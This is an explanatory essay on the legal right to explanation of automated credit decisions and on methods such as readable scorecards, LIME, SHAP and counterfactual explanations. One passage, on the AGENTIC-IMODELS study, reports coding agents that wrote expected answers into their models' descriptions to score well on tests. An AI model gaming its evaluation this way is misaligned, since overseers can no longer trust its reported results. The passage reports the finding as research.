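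The Court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This review procedure resembles de Laat's proposal that oversight bodies see everything while the public sees less. It also requires an official or a judge to weigh the interests in each case, so that work can't be left to the lender's software.

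### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's duty leaves a gap when a person really makes the decision but relies on software. The EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, partly fills it. *EU AI Act*, Article 86, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. An affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, points out that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

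It is less clear whether people can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is in a chapter that kept that date. But a regulation published in July 2026 postponed much of the rest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the obligations of the companies that make and use them, now apply only from 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the main changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), doesn't mention a new date for Article 86.

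A refused applicant could argue that the right to an explanation has existed since August, because lawmakers postponed other provisions but not this one. A lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so it owes no explanation before December 2027. The applicant's reading of the dates is simpler, but the lender's argument isn't frivolous, because Article 86 depends on a category that other articles define. The European Commission's final guidelines on that category are not due until August 2027.

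### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's own rules have not changed, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, if a person could have taken a decision just as effectively, this can count against a company's claim that automating it was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, this would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

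The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, softened parts of the package but seem to have kept this part. The Council's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, then adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Parliament should settle its own in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

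This amendment would make it easier to automate decisions, but it would not by itself remove the duty to explain them. A change to the right of access could do more damage to explanations. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to past cases, including those of the Uber drivers. It found that companies would have broader grounds to refuse a request for data if the person wanted it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. The institute represents one side of such disputes, but its worry is reasonable, because the drivers used access requests to get information that mattered to their claims. The Council's June draft appears narrower than the Commission's proposal here. It concentrates on requests made with abusive intent, which the company would have to demonstrate.

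### Do these explanations do the work of reasons?

A letter explaining an algorithmic decision could satisfy the Court of Justice and still fail to do what reasons do elsewhere in the law. *The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes of reasons in law: making decisions better and more just, giving people due process, respecting human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. It argues that explanations of algorithms fail at or are unsuited to the first three, but are dangerously effective at strengthening authority.

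Having to write reasons improves decisions partly through its effect on the writer. An official who must justify a refusal works more slowly and carefully, and tends to avoid decisions that would be embarrassing to defend. Requiring reasons has no such effect on a model. The paper says it might affect the people who design and deploy the model, but that the effect is probably small and needs more research. That may be too pessimistic. A lender that has to tell every refused applicant which data it used has a reason to drop an input it would be ashamed to name, although it would do this while designing the model rather than while considering an individual application.

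Due process means that people get notice of a decision against them and a chance to contest it. The paper objects that the usual technical methods produce clues for engineers, such as charts of how much each input mattered, which an expert would have to translate for a layperson. This objection is weaker against the kind of explanation the Court suggested, since a layperson can understand "with a longer credit history you would have got the loan" without help. The paper's other objection, that the two sides have opposed interests, is harder to answer. The applicant wants to reverse the decision and the lender wants to defend it, yet the lender chooses the method and writes the letter. If several explanations are available, the lender can pick the one that is hardest to dispute.

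The paper mostly raises questions about agency. It says that giving people reasons treats them as autonomous and worthy of respect, and it leaves open whether a machine can show respect at all. But the lender's staff can adopt an automated letter as their own and take responsibility for it, as they do with any form letter.

The danger is that an explanation can carry authority it doesn't deserve. People comply more readily with a computer's request if it comes with a justification, even an empty one. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, gave coherent explanations of its answers even when the answers were wrong or nonsensical. An applicant who might have complained about a bad decision may therefore accept it. Researchers may be adding to the problem. A 2017 survey of hundreds of papers on explanation found that work aimed at gaining users' trust or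 persuading them had risen sharply, while work aimed at transparency had levelled off or declined.

The paper concludes that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though it concedes that it has no alternative. Its evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that an unchecked explanation may be worse than none, because people will believe it. The same is true of letters that human officials write, where the usual remedy is an appeal to someone independent. The law also doesn't always restrain decision-makers by requiring reasons. Jurors give none, and the law relies instead on their deliberations with one another.

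### An official list of tasks

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance is advisory and predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions, but it is still a useful list of what an organisation has to do before anyone receives an explanation. The first column of this table paraphrases the guidance's six tasks, and the others add the kind of work and the human judgement each involves.

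| Task | Kind of work | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which kinds of explanation to give priority | Setting-up | What the people affected will want to know, and how much is at stake for them |
| Collect and prepare the data with explanation in mind | Setting-up | Whether the inputs will mean anything to a reader |
| Build the system so that staff can extract the information they need | Setting-up | Whether a simpler model would do |
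| Turn the system's results into understandable reasons | Setting-up or case-by-case | Whether a statistical pattern makes sense as a reason |
| Prepare the staff who will use the system | Setting-up | When they should depart from its output |
| Decide how to build and present the explanation | Setting-up, then checking | How much detail to give, and whether readers understand it |

All six tasks call for judgement, but an organisation can do most of the work once, before the first decision. The exception is turning results into reasons, where the amount of work depends on the model. Our lender refuses only one kind of applicant, so its staff could write one letter for everyone they refuse. Nobody could write letters in advance for every combination of HART's 34 inputs, so a person or a program would have to write each explanation.

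## Choosing a model that can be read directly

A lender that uses a readable model doesn't need anyone to translate its results into reasons, because the model's rules or points are the reasons. The main kinds of readable model are scorecards, rule lists, small decision trees and additive models.

### The main kinds

A points card gives each fact about a person a whole number of points and compares the total with a cut-off. People wrote such cards by hand long before machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions one from 1928 that scored offenders partly on whether they were a "ne'er do well". A learning algorithm can now choose the facts and the points. One card made this way predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and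 various records of previous arrests add further points. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and a total of 4 means a 95% risk.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates in Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

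A small decision tree uses the same kind of questions as each tree in HART's forest, but there is only one tree and it stops after a few questions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares readable models, limits trees to six questions in a row because deeper trees typically grow to hundreds or thousands of decision points.

An additive model draws one curve for each input. To score a person, a program reads off the height of each curve at that person's value and adds the heights up:

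g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value that everyone gets, f₁ is the curve for the first input, and g is a fixed function that links the probability to the total. A points card is a simple additive model whose curves are steps with whole-number heights. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, and people can view each of these terms as a coloured grid.

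An algorithm can keep a model short by minimising the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model under such a penalty is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm behind the Florida list did it in under a minute.

### A points card for the lender

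Suppose our lender replaces its learned table with a points card. Everyone starts with 10 points, a low income adds 30, a short credit history adds 20, and the lender refuses anyone with 40 or more. The points are not percentages.

| Applicant | Learned model | Decision | Points card | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor short history | 10% | Accept | 10 | Accept |
| Low income only | 30% | Accept | 40 | Refuse |
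| Short history only | 20% | Accept | 30 | Accept |
| Both | 70% | Refuse | 60 | Refuse |

Our applicant scores 60. Software can print the starting points, the points for each fact, the total and the limit, and no officer has to look at the file.

Both models reject the applicant, but they imply different advice. Under the learned model, a longer credit history would be enough to get the loan. Under the card, it would leave the applicant at 40 points, still too few for approval, and only a higher income would help. Someone who spent two years building a credit history would therefore get a loan from only one of the two lenders, although both had given true reasons.

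The models differ because the card only adds its points, which leaves out the interaction between the two facts. A pair term can fix this. If the card gave 20 points for low income, 10 for short history and another 30 for having both, it would reproduce the learned model's four numbers exactly. Two inputs make only one pair, but HART's 34 inputs would make 561, and a model that included them all would no longer be readable.

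The two models may be too close in accuracy to choose between them on that basis. They disagree only about people with a low income and a long history, 70% of whom repay. The learned model is therefore correct for 70% of this group and the card for 30%. If one applicant in twenty belongs to the group, the card's overall accuracy is two percentage points lower than the learned model's.

### Equally good models with different reasons

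A lender can often choose among many models that are about equally accurate. This is called the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind whose error is within some small margin of the best one's. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the effect as common in noisy prediction tasks such as forecasting reoffending. Listing the whole set is usually infeasible, but researchers can search it for models with a property they want, such as treating groups more equally.

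Two models in the set can explain the same prediction differently, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes. This is also true of readable models. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared methods of training additive models and found that equally accurate ones could contain different or even contradictory patterns. Models that used only a few inputs sometimes missed patterns in the data and were unfair to rare groups, so the model with the fewest inputs isn't always the best one to publish.

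The lender therefore has some choice over which reasons its applicants hear. It could choose a model that lets them succeed by building up a credit history, or one that doesn't. If the models are equally accurate, the lender can't use the data to decide between them.

### Rudin's case

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

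A common way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group their case is in.

A model that imitates another could always give the same answers and still rely on different facts. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

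This argument is convincing against explanations that imitate the model, but some after-the-fact explanations don't imitate it. "With a longer history you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box, and a program can check it by running the model on the altered facts. Rudin objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that such statements don't help an official combine the model's score with facts outside the database. The second objection is stronger. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, which they could see at once if the model were a points card.

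Rudin also worries about typing errors. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong on a form with 130 questions, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. That is a good reason to use fewer inputs, but a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem. In fact, Rudin thinks COMPAS would probably count as readable if its owner published it.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Under a weaker version of the rule, organisations would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Companies have little reason to choose readable models voluntarily, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule list that anyone can copy.

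### How much accuracy is lost

Rudin claims that there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and more complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful facts. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes, which harms the people they misjudge. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 tabular datasets. This table gives the results for three credit datasets. The scores are AUCs, which measure how often a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Logistic regression is in effect an additive model with straight lines instead of curves.

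| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive model with curves | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |

The additive model scores at most 0.009 lower, and on the German data the gap is smaller than the variation from one test to the next, which is about 0.02. These results average several versions of each model, which makes the additive one harder to read, but a version with default settings did about as well (0.864, 0.783 and 0.790). Rudin is therefore nearly right about additive models on credit data. Straight-line models fall further behind, especially on card defaults.

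The additive model does less well on other subjects. In predicting the noise made by an aircraft wing section, its typical error was 80% larger than the best model's. Across all 51 datasets, switching from the additive model to the best model for each one would have cut the error by an average of 14%.

By October 2026 that figure had risen to 21%, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). The increase comes from better competitors, chiefly tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables so that they can predict new cases directly from a set of examples. Switching would have cut the error of the top one, Kumo-Tabular, by only 4%, compared with 17% for LightGBM, an established method that combines many decision trees, and 34% for linear models. So a lender that chooses an additive model loses little accuracy on average compared with boosted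 trees, but may lose a good deal compared with the newest neural networks. The credit results above predate the strongest of those networks, so the gap there may have widened too.

Researchers are also trying to make foundation models more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a modified model that predicts by averaging the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to similar ones. On 55 datasets it was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.05% for a single copy of the original model and 83.33% for several copies combined. A lender could see which past borrowers counted most against an applicant. But the model still uses a neural network to measure similarity, by comparing lists of 512 numbers, so the lender could not say why the applicant resembled those borrowers.

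This makes Rudin's proposed rule harder to apply than it sounds. If "equally well" means exactly as well, a lender could keep its black box for a gain of 0.002, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

### Images, text and speech

Readable models work best when each input means something on its own, as income does. A single pixel or a hundredth of a second of sound does not, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how one pixel affects a diagnosis. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains on images and that readability is much harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build some forms of it into such networks. Erickson and colleagues left tables derived from images, text and audio out of their comparison, so their results don't cover these tasks.

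A lender could use a language model to turn an applicant's covering letter into named facts, such as years in the current job, and give those facts to a points card. People could read how the card scores the facts, but not how the language model extracted them from the letter.

### The work of setting up

Readable models take more work to build. Rudin says that experts in the subject have to define what counts as readable and construct the inputs, and that many organisations lack analysts who can do this. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does. A dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would suit it, so a lender has to try several. Methods that aim for very short models also took much longer to train.

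Building a model that people can read can lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

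In the best-known example of what people find by reading a model, a research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule-learning program trained on some of the project's data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

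The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model.

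In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model and the records of 14,199 patients. The model had 56 terms, including 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and was slightly more accurate than a random forest (AUC 0.858 against 0.846). It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time anyone could see the asthma graph and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

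A program could have drawn all 56 graphs, but seeing that the asthma graph was dangerous took medical knowledge. Redrawing it takes even more, because most of the asthma patients received intensive care, and nobody can tell from the records how many would have died without that care. Readers also need to know how the records were made. The heart-rate graph looks odd because 91% of patients are recorded as having a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that it was normal.

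Whether a pattern needs fixing depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose the treatment.

A lender could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its staff used to lend to people with short credit histories only if a parent guaranteed the loan. Few of those borrowers would have defaulted, so a scorecard learned from those records might treat a short history as a good sign. Staff would probably notice this rule because it looks wrong, but they would be much less likely to notice a misleading rule that fitted their expectations.

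### AI agents that design readable models

AI agents can now do some of the design work. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a new type of model, test it, and revise it repeatedly without human help. The agents aimed for accurate predictions on 65 datasets and a printed description of the model that a language model could use to answer questions. For example, the language model might have to work out what the new model would predict for a given case, or what change in an input would produce a given result.

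Nine runs produced 467 models. One of the best, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as a tabular foundation model called TabPFN. The language model correctly answered 71% of the questions held back from development when using HingeEBM's description, compared with 17% for TabPFN. Some of the agents' models scored well on the development questions but much worse on the held-back ones, and the researchers found that the agents had often written the expected answers into these models' descriptions.

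Singh and colleagues then gave the best designs to agents that analyse data. The agents scored 8% to 73% higher on a set of 13 analysis problems than they did with standard tools, and the weakest agents gained most.

These results show that software can take over much of the search for a good type of model. Three months of a $100 subscription would cover the runs that used one of the two coding agents. But the readers were language models, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their measure reflects what people find readable. The models they read also predicted quantities rather than making yes-or-no decisions. Some of the models' descriptions are simplified, which is a more serious problem for a refused applicant. HingeEBM prints a plain equation with one slope per input but calculates its predictions with a more complicated formula, so its description is an after-the-fact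 explanation and may be unfaithful.

The agents also worked with datasets that people had already assembled. Their two goals, accuracy and readability, did not reward them for noticing a rule like the one about asthma, and a model containing that rule could have received a perfect score on both.

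## Calculating which facts made the difference

A lender that can't interpret its model can still test it by changing one fact in an applicant's file, noting how the predicted risk changes, and repeating this thousands of times. Three common methods of explaining a decision after the fact work this way. LIME fits a simple model to the results for cases like the applicant's. SHAP divides the score among the facts in the applicant's file. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision.

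Our lender's model has only four rows, so it doesn't need these methods, but it is a good test of them because anyone can check the arithmetic. Its predicted risks are 10% with neither a low income nor a short history, 30% with only a low income, 20% with only a short history, and 70% with both. The cut-off is 40%.

### LIME: a simple copy around one applicant

A model can be complicated as a whole and still behave simply around one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built on this idea with LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is one of the imitations that Rudin distrusts, but it only has to imitate the model near one case. It works in five steps:

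1. Describe the case as a set of facts that a program can switch on or off.
2. Make altered versions of the case by switching off random selections of facts.
3. Run the model on every version.
4. Give each version a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the results, usually limited to a few facts. The points it gives each fact are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the copy g that minimises

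L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the model, z is an altered version of the original, and Ω is a penalty for the copy's complexity. L adds up the copy's squared errors, weighting each by how closely z resembles the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

With two facts there are only four versions, so the versions don't need to be chosen at random. This table shows how the copy changes as the neighbourhood narrows, with each altered fact counted as a distance of 1.

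| Width σ | Points for low income | Points for short history | Copy's prediction for the applicant (truth: 70%) | Copy's prediction for someone with neither problem (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, so all four cases count equally | 35 | 25 | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 39 | 29 | 65% | −3% |
| 1 | 48 | 38 | 69.5% | −17% |
| Close to 0 | 50 | 40 | 70% | −20% |

A low income adds 20 points to the risk of someone with a long history and 50 points to the risk of someone with a short one. The widest copy gives the average, 35. The narrowest gives 50, the figure for people with a short history like the applicant's. Neither number is a mistake, and nothing in the model determines which width to use. The narrow copy is exact for the applicant and for anyone who differs from them in either income or history, but it gives an impossible risk of −20% for people who differ in both. Ribeiro and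 colleagues accept that no simple copy may fit if the model bends sharply near the case, and suggest measuring the copy's error and showing it to the reader.

LIME's users also have to choose a scale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the copy can imitate either the model's probabilities or a stretched version of them called log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit. Log-odds suit a weighted sum better but are harder for a reader to interpret. The choice hardly matters for our applicant, since a low income gets 58% of the points on the first scale and 59% on the second when all four cases count equally.

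The choice of facts to switch off matters more. For photographs, LIME usually greys out patches of the image. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the colour was the reason, so someone has to think of testing colour.

LIME's best-known success also needed a human reader. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the test messages, which were kept out of its training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A person had to recognise that the words LIME found have nothing to do with religion.

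### SHAP: dividing up the score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP, treating the facts as the team and the score as the winnings.

The program starts from a comparison case, swaps in the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how far each swap moves the score. Suppose the comparison case is someone with neither the low income nor the short history, whose risk is 10%. If the program swaps in the low income first, the risk rises to 30%, and adding the short history raises it to 70%, so income gets 20 points and history gets 40. In the other order, the risk rises from 10% to 20% and then to 70%, so history gets 10 points and income gets 50. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 35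 points for income and 25 for history. They add up to 60 points, the difference between the applicant's risk and the comparison case's.

For any number of facts n, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S are the applicant's and the rest come from the comparison group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. With only two facts in total, this share is always one half.

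Lundberg and Lee's main theorem gives a reason for preferring this division. Among explanations that give each fact a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values have all of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a fact that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its number doesn't fall.

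LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties. The widest copy in the table gives the applicant 62.5% instead of 70%. Lundberg and Lee show that a particular way of weighting the altered versions makes a LIME-style copy produce the Shapley values. It gives infinite weight to the unaltered case and to the version with every fact switched off, so the copy must get both exactly right. For our applicant, it must return 70% for the unaltered case and 10% with both facts switched off, and the best way to split the 60 points between the two facts is again 35 and 25.

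The theorem is a good argument for Shapley's division, but it takes v as given. Someone still has to decide what counts as the model's output and what replaces the applicant's facts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a Shapley value reported without those choices "an underdetermined quantity".

The credit each fact gets also depends on which output the lender explains. Income gets more credit than the other fact for the predicted risk. If the lender explains the refusal instead, each fact gets half the credit, because the starting point is someone with neither problem, who would be refused with both problems but not with only one.

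### Compared with whom?

The comparison group makes a much larger difference. This table gives the Shapley values for the same applicant and model, with different people as the comparison group.

| Comparison | Average risk in the comparison | Points for income | Points for history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| Someone with only a low income | 30% | 0 | 40 |
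| Someone with only a short history | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| People with low incomes, half of whom have short histories | 50% | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, income gets nothing because everyone in the group has a low income too. A lender could choose this group to keep income out of its letters without stating anything false.

The middle rows answer the applicant's earlier questions about the neighbour with an equally low income and the cousin with an equally short history. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to such questions, which take the form "Why P rather than Q?", where the comparison group supplies Q. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person asking for the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately, and that software should not hide it in its settings.

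According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary on American rules for credit refusal letters describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons for a refusal. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

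These examples can lead to different letters. The accepted people closest to our lender's limit are those with a low income and a long history, at 30%. A lender that calculated Shapley values against them would give the short history as the only reason. If the lender compared the refused applicant with all applicants instead, the leading reason would depend on who applies. Suppose every applicant with a short history also has a low income. Income is then the leading reason as long as more than four applicants have neither problem for each one who has only a low income. If the lender advertises in a poorer district and the ratio falls below four, history becomes the leading reason, although neither the model nor the refused applicant has changed.

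The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but this does little to establish which reasons are principal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines the term, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) finds that the rules ask for clear and well-supported reasons but prescribe no method for finding them. Mathematics can't settle the question either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with people who only just passed, but notes that the choice of reference does not follow from Shapley's rule.

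That paper identifies another decision, which arises because many inputs in real credit files describe nearly the same thing. It calculates one value for a whole block of inputs, such as those about credit cards. A large value for the block doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the credit limit too low, so someone has to decide which one to name in the letter.

### When facts go together

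The calculation so far mixes the applicant's facts freely with other people's. If facts are strongly correlated, this produces unrealistic people, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of credit history. Researchers call this free mixing the interventional version. In the conditional version, the program fills in the missing facts only from people who share the facts already known.

In a comparison group where half the people have both problems and half have neither, low incomes and short histories always go together. The interventional values are 17.5 for income and 12.5 for history. In the conditional version, each gets 15, because learning either fact reveals the other. If the model had not used credit history, the conditional version would still have given history half the total, because it reveals income.

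Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but to simplify the calculation they assume that facts are independent, which in effect gives the interventional version. The interventional version seems better for a refusal letter, because the American commentary requires reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored" and the conditional version can include a factor that the model never used. An epidemiologist who wants to know which facts carry information about a disease might reasonably prefer the conditional version.

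### The same question, a different answer

Comparing an applicant with every past applicant takes time, so programs often use a random sample of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the program draws a new sample. In one example, a model refuses a loan, and the explanation lists the amount of credit, existing credit lines and length of the loan. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account and credit history instead.

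How often the leading fact changes between runs depends heavily on the data. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100 people and explained each case five times. With a neural network trained on German credit records, the most common leading fact came first in about 96–97% of runs. With the same type of network and the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs gave different leading facts 42.9% of the time. A more careful sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions the model made with high confidence.

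A lender could get the same answer every time by reusing one sample, but that sample could still be a poor one. Hwang and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the comparison group with a compact summary of it. Repeated runs agreed much more closely, but the top three facts often differed substantially from those calculated with all the training records. The researchers recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much it varies. That is sensible for an auditor, but an applicant can do little with the information that income came first in three runs out of five.

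### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling people what would have to be different for them to get a different score, if everything else about them stayed the same. An ideal explanation of this kind changes as little as possible. A program finds one by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant, x′ is the altered applicant, y′ is the score they need and d measures how much has changed. The program keeps raising λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the altered applicant's score is close enough to y′.

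Our applicant has two such explanations, one about a longer history and one about a higher income. Both are true, and each changes a single fact.

The Shapley values would be a poor substitute here because they divide up the whole gap between the applicant and someone with neither problem, rather than predicting what one change would do. An applicant told that history contributed 25 points might subtract 25 from 70, get 45%, and conclude that a longer history would not be enough. The real figure is 30%, because removing either problem also removes the extra risk of having both. LIME's narrowest copy gives the right answers for single changes, 70 − 40 = 30 and 70 − 50 = 20.

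To pick the closer of the two counterfactuals, a program has to compare euros with years. The 2017 paper suggests dividing each change by the typical spread of that fact:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose our applicant is €400 a month short of an adequate income and two years short of an adequate history, and that the MADs among all applicants are €1,000 and four years. Dividing each shortfall by its MAD gives a distance of 0.4 for income and 0.5 for history, so the program recommends a higher income. If the lender measures the spread only among people with low incomes, the MAD for income might be €250. The distance for income is then 1.6, and the program recommends a longer history. So this method also depends on a comparison group, which the applicant never sees.

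The 2017 paper shows that a poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic proposals. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the program looked for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With an ordinary squared distance, it proposed a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and being white. American grade averages normally stop at about 4. With the spread-adjusted distance, it left the grade average unchanged and proposed an exam score of 33.5 and being white. The program had at first proposed fractional and negative values for race, so the researchers had to stop it from treating race as a continuous scale.

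A counterfactual that changes a black student's race to white is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network treated black students worse. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result.

Assuming that everything else stays the same is often unrealistic too. Someone who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time in their current job, and a lender may count that against them. The 2017 paper suggests combining such changes, but it argues against requiring lenders to model how all of a person's circumstances affect one another, because such models are very hard to build and to explain to the public. It favors counterfactuals because people can use them without understanding the model that made the decision. A single counterfactual may name something a person can't change,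 so the paper recommends giving several different ones, chosen with the person's abilities and circumstances in mind.

### How much calculation it takes

LIME's running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run and how many altered versions the user wants. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 versions. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. Counterfactuals also take fairly little computation for neural networks, because the search can use the same optimisation software that trains them.

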